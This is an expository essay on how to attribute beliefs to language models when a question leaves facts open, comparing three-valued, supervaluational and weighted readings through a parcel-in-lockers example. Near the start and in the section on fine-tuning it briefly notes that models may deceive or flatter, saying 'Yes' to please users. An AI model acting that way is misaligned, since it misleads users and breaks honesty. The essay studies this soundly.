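# Attributing beliefs to language models when the question leaves facts open

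## What an underspecified question is and what it means for a model to believe an answer

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer questions that their input does not settle. Suppose a model receives a short text stating that a parcel is in exactly one of lockers 1, 2 and 3, with no indication of which. A user asks "Is the parcel in locker 1?" and the model replies "Yes". It is natural to say that the model believes the parcel is in locker 1, and it matters whether that is true. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, point out that deception means knowingly misleading someone, so nobody can tell whether the "Yes" was deceptive without some view of what the model believed.

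A single "Yes" is weak evidence for any such view. It could express a belief that the parcel is in locker 1, in which case the model would also deny that it is in locker 2 and would open locker 1 first if it controlled the doors. It could be a guess that the model would drop as soon as the user accepted "the text leaves that open" as an answer. Or it could be a default response that depends little on the question. For example, a model that tends to agree will also answer "Yes" about lockers 2 and 3 in fresh conversations, although the parcel can be in only one locker.

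A model can guess well enough to appear to know the answer. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a mid-sized open model, Qwen3-30B, medical questions with part of the patient information missing, and told it to pick an option without asking anything. It chose correctly on 58% to 69% of questions across three sets, compared with 86% to 91% when it had the full information. General medical background accounted for most of its accuracy. The same researchers also describe how a model can reach a confident answer by silently assuming default values for facts it never asked about. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that the same model can show quite different awareness of ambiguity when asked to answer a question than when asked to analyse it. So the model that replied "Yes" might, on a different prompt, have pointed out that the text does not settle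 the matter.

### Five ways for an answer to stay open

In the parcel case, a fact is missing from the text. Huang, Zhang and colleagues define this exactly. They treat a problem as a set of variables, constraints on those variables, and any values the text supplies, then collect every full assignment of values that fits. If all these assignments give the same answer, the answer is known. Otherwise, the problem is underspecified. We call each full assignment a completion. The parcel text has three completions, one per locker. "The parcel is in locker 1" is true in one and false in two, so the text is underspecified for that question, but not for "Is the parcel in a locker?", because all three completions agree. If the text also said that locker 1 is empty, two completions would remain. The answer to the question about locker 1 would then be no, but the question of where the parcel is would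 still have no answer.

An ambiguous word can also leave an answer open. If the text places the lockers "next to the bank" and the user asks whether they are near water, the answer depends on whether "bank" means a riverside or a branch office. Huang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish such ambiguity, where it is unclear which problem the user means to pose, from their own topic, where the problem is clear but information about the case is missing. They add that ambiguity is easier to notice because the request contains the competing readings, while nothing in it points to a missing fact.

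Vagueness is a different problem from a missing fact or an ambiguous word. Suppose the parcel weighs nine kilograms and the user asks whether it is heavy. People use "heavy" without a sharp cutoff, so the answer can be unclear even though the weight is known and the word has only one relevant sense.

A sentence can also contain names that refer to nothing. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses sentences such as "The city of *Staakess* is located in *Soldovadago*". A generator produced both names by imitating the letter patterns of real ones. No further research would reveal the city's country, because the city does not exist.

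Finally, the model may never have learned the fact. For example, a question might ask whether the sender's home village had a post office in 1950. If it did, but no text in the model's training data mentions it, then the question is well specified and has a true answer that the model hasn't learned.

Empty names are easy to confuse with unlearned facts. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* labels its sentences about invented places "neither" true nor false because a model could not have captured anything about them. The same reasoning applies to the sentence about the village post office, which is true. The label is defensible as a description of what the model has learned, but as a description of the sentences themselves it fits only those with invented names.

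Mixing of this sort is common. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, count a question as underspecified when its interpretation needs context that the reader lacks, and they sort such questions into four types:

- a missing component ("what's the capital?", with no country)
- an ambiguous word or reference ("the Giants", a football team or a baseball team)
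- an open perspective (whether the First World War "broke out" politically or militarily)
- an open standard (the "best" smartwatches)

The main dataset merges three collections whose annotators had used different terminology, and reduces their labels to yes or no. A classifier model then marked between 16% and 53% of the questions in four widely used benchmarks as underspecified. These shares are rough, because the classifier matched the existing labels on only 71% of questions, and on 77% of an expert-checked set. For example, it flagged a question about the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. It did so because accounts of the death conflict, but that is uncertainty about a historical fact rather than a problem with the question's wording.

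*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) separates the cases better. It tests abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the input does not settle the matter, in six categories: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, underspecified context and underspecified intent. In its example of missing information, a dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner does not mention the dog's weight. This is the parcel case with higher stakes. But the paper describes the categories as "neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive", and an average over all six mixes very different failures. For example, asking "Which bank?" is a good response to an ambiguity, but a model that asks which locker the user means by "locker 1" has misunderstood the question.

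### From text to next-token probabilities

To produce the "Yes", the program first splits the parcel text and the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for the question mark at the end can include information about the three lockers and one parcel. A small neural network then transforms each list. From the last token's list in the final layer, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software selects one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

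Suppose the probabilities after the parcel question are 0.6 for "Yes", 0.25 for "No" and 0.1 for "The", with the rest scattered. The 0.6 is the probability that the word "Yes" comes next, not the model's confidence that the parcel is in locker 1. The parcel's location is only one influence on that probability. Others are how often people answer "Yes" to questions with this wording and how a careful writer would begin. The 0.1 for "The" may come from sentences like "The text leaves that open". If the user asks "Which locker is it in?" instead, the model computes a new distribution over "1", "2", "3" and everything else, which need not agree with the first. A lopsided distribution also doesn't show that the model has found grounds for an answer. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), reviewing earlier work, cites a test called DUST in which language models showed little uncertainty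 when interpreting underspecified sentences.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model's internal states can carry information without being beliefs, just as tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife. Even if those states represent the world, they might not be beliefs, because truth is the standard of correctness for belief but not for every kind of representation. For example, someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not. During pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, engineers adjust a model to predict how text continues. An internal state serves that purpose if it improves the predictions, and a simple but false picture of the world could do that well. By this argument, a model that has only been pre-trained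 has no beliefs about parcels or anything else.

The argument is weaker for the chatbots that people use. Developers fine-tune those models, typically by training them towards the answers that people rate higher. Hofweber and colleagues hold that if raters reward truthfulness, truth can become part of what the internal states are for, and the states can then be beliefs. But Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) remark in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that fine-tuning also makes models better at telling users what they want to hear, which can lead to the default "Yes".

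Herrmann and Levinstein are also less worried about pre-training. They argue that what a system is trained for does not settle how it succeeds. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains. The two positions differ over whether tracking the truth as a means to some other end is enough for belief. If it is, even a pre-trained model could have beliefs. Neither position by itself lets us infer a belief about the parcel from a token probability. Hofweber and colleagues do propose a way to compute a model's credence (its degree of belief, as a number between 0 and 1) from next-token probabilities, but whether models have credences at all is disputed.

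### Two accounts of belief attribution

Interpretationism holds that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour, assuming it acts rationally on them. Its inner workings are not directly relevant. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, stress that beliefs and desires must be attributed together, because a belief predicts behaviour only when combined with a desire. For example, one hypothesis might be that the model believes the parcel is in locker 1 and wants to help the user fetch it. On this account, the model has that belief if the hypothesis predicts its answers about all three lockers and the door it chooses to open, and does so better than rivals such as "it has no view and tends to agree with people".

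Goldstein and Levinstein worry most about instability. Small changes to a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to find one set of beliefs that predicts all of it. One response they consider is to treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs. This suits the parcel example fairly well because the parcel exists only in the user's text. If anything has a belief about the parcel, it is the model together with that conversation (an instance, in Smolin and Wilder's terms), not the trained model in general. But this response doesn't help if the instance switches between "Yes" and "No" when the user rewords the question. The other response is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the shifting outputs, so the model does not always say what it believes. That may be true, but then an interpreter can't identify the belief from answers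 alone and needs a wider range of behaviour to work from.

The representational account also requires an internal state that represents the parcel as being in locker 1 and plays the role of a belief in producing the model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think language models are easier to assess on this account, because researchers can inspect and alter every number inside a model, whereas its behaviour provides a much narrower range of evidence than a human life does. Herrmann and Levinstein give four conditions that an internal state can meet to varying degrees. The better it meets them, the more sense it makes to call it a belief.

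Accuracy requires that what researchers read off the model's state be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer and the researchers do know it, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Accuracy alone is a weak test, since many other properties, such as being both true and easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any usable set of questions. In earlier work, the same two philosophers re-examined a method that had scored above 80% on common facts, using test sentences without negations. When they added negations ("Paris is not the capital of France"), accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The condition can't be applied directly to the parcel example, because the text supplies no right answer to check against. The closest suggestion, in a footnote, is to include claims that no model could reasonably hold a firm belief about, such as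 that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even.

Coherence does apply directly. If the state records on-or-off beliefs, they should be logically consistent, or nearly so; if it records degrees of belief, they should obey the rules of probability. Rewording should make no difference, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading. The method must also work on sentences combined with "and", "or" and "not". Researchers can test all this without knowing the answers. For example, they can check that the model does not firmly place the parcel in two lockers at once, even if they don't know where it is. But coherence alone is too weak a test, because many things other than the model's own beliefs are also coherent, such as the beliefs of most Westerners.

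Uniformity requires that one decoding method work across subject matters, for parcels as well as the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic condition because without it, nobody could carry a method over from questions with known answers to questions without them, such as the parcel question. They cite some weak evidence against uniformity. In one study, the internal pattern separating true from false differed between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

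Use requires the model to draw on the state, as it would on a belief, when it determines its output. Researchers can test this by changing the state. Suppose they push the model's internal record of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, then ask the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper over an umbrella, it was using that record. In the parcel example, they would alter whatever the model records about locker 1 and check whether it sends the user to a different door.

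### Three sources of evidence and three readings

The simplest evidence comes from sampled answers. Because software picks each token partly at random, a researcher can ask a model the parcel question a hundred times and count the answers. Seventy "Yes" answers show a tendency to say "Yes", which could reflect a partial belief or a habit of agreeing. Asking about lockers 2 and 3 as well helps to distinguish the two.

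Researchers can also ask a model for a probability outright and compare the reply with the model's choices. When the subjects are people, economists can reward honest reports with money. Under the Brier score, a person who announces probability *x* for a claim receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. Someone whose credence in locker 1 is 0.7 can expect 79 cents by announcing 0.7 but only 70 cents by announcing certainty, and no other announcement has a higher expected payment than the honest one. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, a model cannot collect the money and might not care about it. Smolin and Wilder instead ask a model for many different outputs about the same case, including a numerical probability and decisions at various stakes, and test whether one hidden number predicts them all. For the parcel, this would mean checking a stated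 70% against the locker the model opens and the bets it accepts.

A probe is a small classifier that receives some of the model's internal activity, but not the prompt, and learns to read a property such as truth from it. Probes have worked well on properties other than truth. For example, Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes recovered the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but, as with the snow tracks, that is not enough for belief. Only the kind of interference that the use condition requires can show whether the model relies on the information. Probe scores are also hard to interpret when a question is open. A probe fitted to sentences that are plainly true or plainly false will still return a score for "The parcel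 is in locker 1", and a score in the middle could mean several things.

What it could mean for a model to believe an answer depends on what kind of state we take the model to be in. On the three-valued reading, the state marks each statement as true, false or undetermined, and "The parcel is in locker 1" is undetermined. On the supervaluational reading, the state is a set of completions, and the model believes whatever is true in all of them, for example that the parcel is in one of the three lockers. On the probabilistic reading, the state gives each statement a degree of belief that obeys the rules of probability, say 0.7 for locker 1, 0.2 for locker 2 and 0.1 for locker 3.

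## The three-valued reading: true, false or undetermined

In *Introduction to Metamathematics* (1952), Stephen Kleene developed a logic for computations that may never finish. A program that checks whether a number has some property can return "true" or "false", or it can run forever and return nothing. Kleene added a third value for the last case and defined how to apply "not", "and" and "or" to it. On the three-valued reading, a language model's state gives each simple statement one of these three values, and the value of every compound statement depends only on the values of its parts.

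"Not" swaps true and false and leaves undetermined unchanged. For "and" and "or", Kleene gave a strong and a weak version (the order of A and B makes no difference):

| A | B | A and B (strong) | A or B (strong) | A and B (weak) | A or B (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | true |
| true | undetermined | undetermined | true | undetermined | undetermined |
| true | false | false | true | false | true |
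| undetermined | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined |
| undetermined | false | false | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined |
| false | false | false | false | false | false |

In the strong version, one true part makes an "or" statement true, and one false part makes an "and" statement false. In the weak version, one undetermined part makes the compound undetermined. The Open Logic Project's *Kleene logics*, part of a free textbook, explains the difference in terms of computation. If a machine evaluates part A and then part B, it gets stuck whenever A never finishes. If it evaluates both in parallel, it can stop as soon as either result determines the value of the compound.

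Suppose the parcel text also mentions that the sender lives in Oslo. "The parcel is in locker 1 or the sender lives in Oslo" is then true under the strong tables and undetermined under the weak ones. The strong result is clearly better here, because the sender living in Oslo makes the sentence true wherever the parcel is. The weak tables make more sense if the third value means "nonsense", an interpretation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* describes. A clause about an invented city might make any sentence that contains it nonsense, which isn't true of a clause about an unopened locker. The rest of this section uses the strong tables unless it mentions the weak ones.

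### What happens when information arrives

Kleene also gave the three values a meaning that suits the parcel example better than "never finishes". For a fixed state of knowledge, they can stand for "known to be true", "known to be false" and "unknown whether true or false". The parcel is still either in locker 1 or not, and the third value, "undetermined", means only that the information so far does not settle which.

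If a table makes "A or B" true while A is undetermined, the result must hold whether A turns out true or false, because there is no information about A to use. Kleene calls tables that meet this condition regular, and the strong tables are the regular ones that settle as many cases as possible. Since every step in evaluating a compound meets the condition, the whole evaluation does too. New information can therefore make an undetermined statement true or false, but it can't change a statement that is already true or false. Not every three-valued logic has this property. The original one, by Jan Łukasiewicz, has a different table for "if", which Kleene points out is not regular.

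Now suppose the user adds that locker 1 is empty. "In locker 1" becomes false, and so does "in 1 and in 2". "Not in locker 1" becomes true. "In 1 or in 2" stays undetermined until someone looks in locker 2. Nothing the user adds later can reverse the settled values. But if the user withdraws information, for example by writing "sorry, I misread the label", the values may change in any direction.

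This gives a way to check an answer. If a model answers "Yes" about locker 1 and then "No" after the prompt adds that the locker is empty, its "Yes" was not a settled value, or at least not one the text supported. On the three-valued reading, the correct answer would have been "undetermined".

### Where the tables lose information

Before anyone opens a locker, the three simple statements "in 1", "in 2" and "in 3" are all undetermined. The tables then give:

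| Statement about the parcel | Value by Kleene's tables | Completions in which it is true |
|---|---|---|
| in 1 | undetermined | 1 of 3 |
| in 1 or not in 1 | undetermined | 3 of 3 |
| in 1 and in 2 | undetermined | 0 of 3 |
| in 1, 2 or 3 | undetermined | 3 of 3 |

The first result is what we want. The second is odd. "Not in 1" is undetermined because "in 1" is, and joining two undetermined statements with "or" gives another undetermined statement, even though one of the two has to be true. The third leaves open something the text rules out. The fourth is the worst, because the text states outright that the parcel is in one of the three lockers.

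Every table returns "undetermined" when all its inputs are undetermined, so in this state any statement about the lockers built from these three with "not", "and" and "or" is also undetermined, including truisms and contradictions. The Open Logic Project uses the same argument to show that neither of Kleene's logics has any tautologies, meaning statements that are true whatever values their parts have.

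Marking stated sentences as true by hand, and using the tables for all others, works for questions that repeat the text but can fail for those that reword it or follow from it. "In 1, 2 or 3" is then true because it is in the text. "It is false that all three lockers are empty" means the same thing, but it is a different sentence, so its value still comes from the tables and is undetermined. If the user then adds that locker 1 is empty, it follows that the parcel is in 2 or 3, but this is also undetermined because nobody stated it.

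Marking more sentences by hand would fix each of these cases, but infinitely many sentences follow from the text. The marks would also defeat the purpose of the three-valued reading, which was to make the value of an "or" statement depend only on the values of its parts. "In 1 or in 2" and "in 1, 2 or 3" both have only undetermined parts, yet the first would be undetermined and the second true.

A more systematic repair is to treat the text as a premise and work out what follows from it. Strong Kleene logic has no tautologies, but it has valid inferences. In full, the premise is "in 1 and not in 2 and not in 3, or in 2 and not in 1 and not in 3, or in 3 and not in 1 and not in 2". By the tables, this is true only if one of its three long parts is true, and each part settles all three lockers. To find what follows, a reasoner would have to consider all three cases and keep whatever is true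 in every one. That gives the right answers, including "in 1 or not in 1". But it amounts to checking truth in every completion, which is the supervaluational reading, and the model would have to do much more than look up values in a table.

### The argument from cost

The main argument for the three-valued reading is that it needs little computation. Once the simple statements have values, a compound with fifty connectives takes fifty look-ups, in a single pass from the smallest parts to the whole. Checking every completion can take far longer, because twenty independent yes-or-no facts have about a million completions, and three hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

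There are better methods than checking the completions one at a time, but none is known to be fast on every formula, where "fast" means that the running time is at most polynomial in the formula's length. Deciding whether a propositional formula (one built from simple statements with "not", "and" and "or") is true in every completion is coNP-complete. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that deciding whether a formula can be true at all is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A fast test for truth in every completion would do the same, because a formula can be true exactly when its negation is not true in every completion.

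Database designers have faced the same choice. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, handles missing entries with a three-valued logic. *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020) describes the alternative, which is to return only the answers that are true in every possible world the incomplete database allows. Finding those answers can be coNP-hard. SQL's method is efficient, but it misses some of those answers and returns some that are not true in every world. The strong tables alone explain only the missed answers. They never reverse a settled value, so whatever they mark true is true in every completion. The unwarranted answers must therefore come from other parts of SQL.

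A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can't check a million completions before producing the next word. It might well use something like Kleene's tables instead.

But this shows only that a model could use the tables, not that any model does. A model could also, for example, fill in the missing facts with one plausible guess and evaluate the compound in that completion, which also takes one pass. The silent default values that Huang, Zhang and colleagues describe look more like this than like Kleene's tables. The hardness result also concerns the worst case, and the parcel has only three completions, which are easy to check. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers is also not restricted to one pass.

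The two shortcuts lead to different mistakes. A model that uses Kleene's tables should fail to affirm "in 1 or not in 1", while a model that picks one completion should affirm it but also give a definite answer about locker 1. Neither mistake would follow just from a shortcut needing little computation, so evidence about which mistakes models make would be much more useful than the argument about computation.

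### Asking a model to verify and to refute

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a system in which a language model supplies values for a many-valued logic. The model judges only simple statements, and a separate reasoning program handles the compounds. For each simple statement, the system asks the model in one prompt whether it can verify the statement and in another whether it can refute it. It takes the majority of three replies to each prompt. The two verdicts together form a pair:

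| Verified? | Refuted? | Meaning | Share, larger models | Share, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true | 21–23% | 19–23% |
| no | yes | false | 36–38% | 27–31% |
| no | no | gap: the model can do neither | 11% | 20% |
| yes | yes | conflict: the model does both | 30–31% | 30% |

Each verdict can also be "undefined" if the reply contains neither of the phrases that the prompt asks for, so there are nine possible pairs of verdicts. No verdict was "undefined" in the tests. Kleene's third value is used here only to label failed replies, while ignorance is represented by the pair "no, no".

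The reasoner applies "not" by swapping the two verdicts. It counts an "and" statement as verified if both parts are verified, and as refuted if either part is refuted. It counts an "or" statement as verified if either part is verified, and as refuted if both parts are refuted. The individual verdicts combine by the weak tables, but the pairs behave as in the strong tables as long as no verdict is undefined and no pair is a conflict. For example, a gap joined by "and" to a false statement gives false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the same fact about the four-valued logic of Nuel Belnap and J. Michael Dunn.

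Belnap wanted the fourth value, conflict, for a computer that collects statements from users who may contradict each other. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so one disagreement about a parcel would let the computer infer any claim about the weather. In the logic that Allen and colleagues use, a conflict about one statement doesn't imply unrelated ones. They also prove that adding the model leaves the logic's proof rules sound and complete. The system stores its first pair for each statement and reuses it, so the model's verdicts function as one more assignment of values, and the proof doesn't depend on whether they are correct.

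The test of the verdicts used 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Half the answers were right and half were wrong. The test ran in May 2025 on six models, three larger (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) and three smaller, with three styles of prompt for each. For comparison, the same models also judged every pair by answering a single true-or-false question.

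The score was macro F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is averaged over true and false answers, with a maximum of 1. The larger models scored 0.70 on GPQA and 0.74 on SimpleQA with two questions, against 0.63 and 0.66 with one. The smaller models gained about 0.05 on each. But the two-question method gave a definite verdict on only 50% to 59% of the pairs and was scored only on those, while the single question covered nearly all of them. The average gain of about 0.06 is modest given that the method skipped nearly half the pairs, many of them presumably hard. A fairer comparison would let the single-question method skip its least confident half too.

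If Kleene's tables described the models' states, the pairs that are neither true nor false should be gaps. Instead, conflicts outnumbered gaps, by almost three to one in the larger models. Allen and colleagues take a conflict to show that the model's knowledge is contradictory, so that no rewording could remove it. Their results give some reason to doubt this. The longer refutation prompts include an instruction to focus on "building an affirmative case for why the answer is incorrect", and a model that tends to comply will find such a case. When the researchers replaced the short prompts with step-by-step ones, the share of definite verdicts fell in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and question set. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, it fell from 74% to 44%. At least some of the indecision seems to come from how the question is asked.

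Each test question also had a right answer, so a gap meant that the model had not learned the answer or was unsure of it, not that the question left it open. The system's drug-safety demonstration is a closer match. The researchers planted false rules, such as one that makes all benzodiazepines non-addictive, and GPT-4o checked the conclusions, contradicting 92 and leaving two gaps. One gap was the claim that aspirin is safe for the heart. Low-dose aspirin protects the heart in some patients and carries a bleeding risk in others, so the claim is undetermined until someone specifies the patient.

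None of this tests whether a model itself combines values as Kleene's tables do, because the reasoner did all the combining. Researchers can look for a third value inside a model by training probes with a third class, but a simpler test would be to ask the model about compound statements. Given the parcel text, the model should be unable to verify or refute "in locker 1". If it also uses the tables, it should be unable to verify that at least one of the three lockers is occupied.

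## The supervaluational reading: true in every way of filling in the facts

Kleene's tables leave "the parcel is in locker 1, 2 or 3" undetermined because they compute its value from its parts, which are all undetermined. The supervaluational reading instead evaluates the sentence in every admissible completion of the text, using the ordinary two-valued rules. A sentence is supertrue if it is true in all of them, superfalse if it is false in all of them, and undetermined if they disagree. On this reading, a model believes the supertrue sentences and nothing else.

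An admissible completion is one that counts. At a minimum it has to fit everything in the text and respect what the words mean, which leaves three for the parcel:

| Statement about the parcel | Parcel in 1 | Parcel in 2 | Parcel in 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in 1 | true | false | false | undetermined |
| in 1 or in 2 | true | true | false | undetermined |
| in 1 or not in 1 | true | true | true | supertrue |
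| in 1, 2 or 3 | true | true | true | supertrue |
| in 1 and in 2 | false | false | false | superfalse |

"In 1 or in 2" and "in 1 or not in 1" both join two undetermined parts, but the first is undetermined and the second is supertrue. No truth table could give both results, because its only inputs are the values of the parts, which are the same in both cases. The results depend on which completions make each part true, and the label "undetermined" doesn't record that.

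New information removes completions. If the user adds that locker 1 is empty, "in 2 or in 3" becomes supertrue. Kleene's tables don't give this result. Removing completions never reverses a settled value, so the supervaluational reading keeps that advantage of the strong tables. The exception is a text that contradicts itself, which has no completions, so every sentence is trivially both true in all of them and false in all of them.

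### Pegasus and the pink blob

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1966) introduced the method in *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic* for names that refer to nothing. On the view he worked with, "Pegasus has a white hind leg" is neither true nor false. Some logicians proposed to fill such gaps with an arbitrary truth value, since nothing depends on the choice. Van Fraassen instead filled them in every possible way and kept what all the ways have in common. Some ways make the Pegasus sentence true and others make it false, so it remains neither true nor false. All of them make "Pegasus has a white hind leg or he does not" true. Similarly, it would be supertrue that the invented city of Staakess is or is not in Soldovadago, but undetermined whether it is there.

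Supervaluations keep excluded middle, the principle that every sentence of the form "P or not P" is true, but give up bivalence, the principle that every sentence is either true or false. Martha Kneale had argued that nobody can do this, because "P" and "it is true that P" are equivalent. Van Fraassen answered that the equivalence only lets us infer each from the other when the premise is true, so nothing follows from it about a P that has no truth value.

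Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) applied the method to vague words. His example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because the two colours exclude each other. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" is as indefinite as "the blob is pink". If the blob is also borderline small, "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite too, because we could sharpen both words so that the blob counts as both. Since "and" sentences with indefinite parts can differ in value, Fine concluded that no three-valued truth table can be right for vague language.

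Fine's name for such ties between open statements is "penumbral connection". Some hold within one word: if Herbert counts as bald, so does a man with fewer hairs. Others hold between words, as with pink and red. A completion, for Fine, is a way of making every vague word precise that respects all these ties, and a vague sentence is true if it is true on every such way. In the parcel text, the words "exactly one" tie the lockers together much as the meanings of "pink" and "red" tie the colours. Fine compares an ambiguous sentence to several pictures printed on top of each other, and a vague one to an unfinished picture with notes in the margin on how to complete it. The parcel text resembles the unfinished picture. (In *The possibility of vagueness*, Fine later proposed a different approach, but his reasons concern vague words, not missing facts.)

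Both philosophers were giving an account of truth, but supertruth cannot be truth in the parcel case. If the parcel is in locker 2, then "the parcel is in locker 2" is true, even if the text leaves the location open. We can instead use supertruth to work out what the text supports, and so what a model that relies on the text should believe and assert. In *Vague, So Untrue*, Braun and Sider (2007) quote David Lewis's remark that supertruth replaces plain truth as the goal of a cooperative speaker. By that standard, "Yes" is the wrong answer about locker 1 even if the parcel is there.

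### Objections to supertruth

"In 1, 2 or 3" is supertrue although none of its three parts is. Many people find this suspicious, because a true "or" statement ought to have a true part. Fine replies with an example that uses an ambiguous word. Suppose John has gone fishing. "John went to the bank or he did not" is true whether "bank" means a riverside or a branch office, yet neither half is true on both meanings. The first half is true if "bank" means a riverside, and the second if it means a branch office.

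Dorr (2005), in *Supervaluationism*, shows that such statements are hard to avoid. If "red and pink" is false of the blob, then by one of De Morgan's laws "not red or not pink" is true of it, and both halves are borderline. Likewise, anyone who accepts that the parcel is not in both locker 1 and locker 2 has to accept that it is either not in locker 1 or not in locker 2, though neither half is settled.

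It is hardly puzzling that a person can believe one of two things is true without believing either one in particular. Someone who has lost their keys, for example, can believe the keys are in the coat or the car without having a belief about which.

A more technical complaint is that supervaluations break familiar rules of inference. Normally, if B follows from A, then "if A, then B" is a logical truth. This rule can fail once the language includes the phrase "the text settles that". Whenever "it is in 1" is supertrue, so is "the text settles that it is in 1", and on one definition of validity the second therefore follows from the first. But "if it is in 1, the text settles that it is in 1" is false in the completion where the parcel is in 1. Williams quotes both Timothy Williamson, who counts such failures against the theory, and Rosanna Keefe, who finds them acceptable. In *Supervaluationism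 and Its Logics*, Varzi (2007) prefers a stricter definition, on which a valid argument must preserve truth within each completion. The step from "it is in 1" to "the text settles that it is in 1" is then invalid, as it should be, because the parcel's location does not determine what anyone wrote about it.

Choosing the completions is a more serious difficulty. Varzi notes that it is hard both in principle and in practice, and that Michael Dummett called it the "hard work" of the theory. The locker question is easy because the text lists the possibilities. But when the user asks whether the parcel is dry, the belief we attribute depends on which completions we choose to admit. If we admit one in which the roof leaks, the model has no belief about the matter; if we don't, it may believe that the parcel is dry.

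The best reply is to treat the set of completions as a hypothesis about the model. A researcher proposes one set and checks whether it predicts the model's answers and choices across many questions. The test works only if the researcher keeps the same set for every question, because any single answer will fit some set.

Fodor and Lepore, in *What Can't Be Evaluated, Can't Be Evaluated*, doubt that completions of vague sentences make sense. Suppose Al has hair on one ninth of his head, and the meaning of "bald" leaves such cases open. A completion that makes Al definitely bald then violates the meaning it was supposed to respect. Fine's answer, which Varzi endorses for some versions of the theory, is that the ways a word could become more precise are already part of its meaning. The objection applies to whether the parcel is "heavy" but not to which locker it is in, because a completion that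 puts the parcel in locker 1 doesn't change the meaning of any word.

A single far-fetched completion can also undo a belief. If we allow a completion in which the clerk who wrote the text misread a label and the parcel is in locker 4, then "in 1, 2 or 3" is undetermined. Almost every ordinary claim is false in some far-fetched completion, so a model that took all such completions seriously would believe little beyond logical truths.

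We could rule out completions that contradict the text. This sentence would then be true in every remaining completion, but the claim that the parcel is dry would not. We could also ignore unlikely completions, but that fails when every completion is unlikely. Suppose the parcel is in one of a thousand lockers, each equally likely. If we drop every completion with a chance below 1%, none remains. If we instead count a claim as believed when it holds in at least 99% of completions, the model believes of each locker that the parcel is not there, while also believing that it is in one of them.

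### Giving the completions weights

Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, keep the completions but measure how much of the total makes a sentence true. Their definitions start from a point *x*, which for our purposes is the parcel text. Each point has a countable set of extensions, here the three completions. A function *P*ₓ gives each extension *e* a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. Within each extension every sentence is true or false by the classical rules. The value of a sentence A at *x* is the total weight of the extensions that make it true:

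sv(A)ₓ = Σ *P*ₓ(*e*), summed over the extensions *e* of *x* in which A is true.

If 1, 2 and 3 have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, then "in 1" gets 0.7, "in 1 or in 2" gets 0.9, "in 1, 2 or 3" gets 1, and "in 1 and in 2" gets 0. In many-valued logics where an "and" sentence takes the lower of its parts' values, "in 1 and in 2" would get 0.2, although it describes something impossible.

These values obey the rules of probability. None is negative. A logical truth holds in every extension, so its value is 1. If A and B exclude each other, no extension makes both true, so the value of "A or B" is the sum of their values. When they can overlap, the sum counts the shared extensions twice and we have to subtract them once:

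sv(A or B)ₓ = sv(A)ₓ + sv(B)ₓ − sv(A and B)ₓ.

The weights also show a problem with using a cutoff for belief. Iacona and Iaquinto define a sentence's improbability as 1 minus its value, and prove that in a classically valid argument the improbability of the conclusion never exceeds the total improbability of the premises. Together with the text, "not in 2" and "not in 3" imply that the parcel is in 1. These premises have improbabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and the text adds 0, so the total is 0.3, which is also the improbability of the conclusion. With a thousand lockers, each premise of the form "not in locker *n*" has an improbability of only 0.001, but the total is 1. The conclusion that the parcel is in none of the lockers can then be certainly false, even though the argument is valid and each premise is nearly certain.

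The numbers can be interpreted in more than one way. On the alethic (truth-related) interpretation, they are degrees of truth, which Iacona and Iaquinto, following Dorothy Edgington, call "verity". This interpretation could suit the question of whether a nine-kilogram parcel is heavy. If the admissible cutoffs are 8 kg, weighted 0.6, and 10 kg, weighted 0.4, then "the parcel is heavy" is true to degree 0.6.

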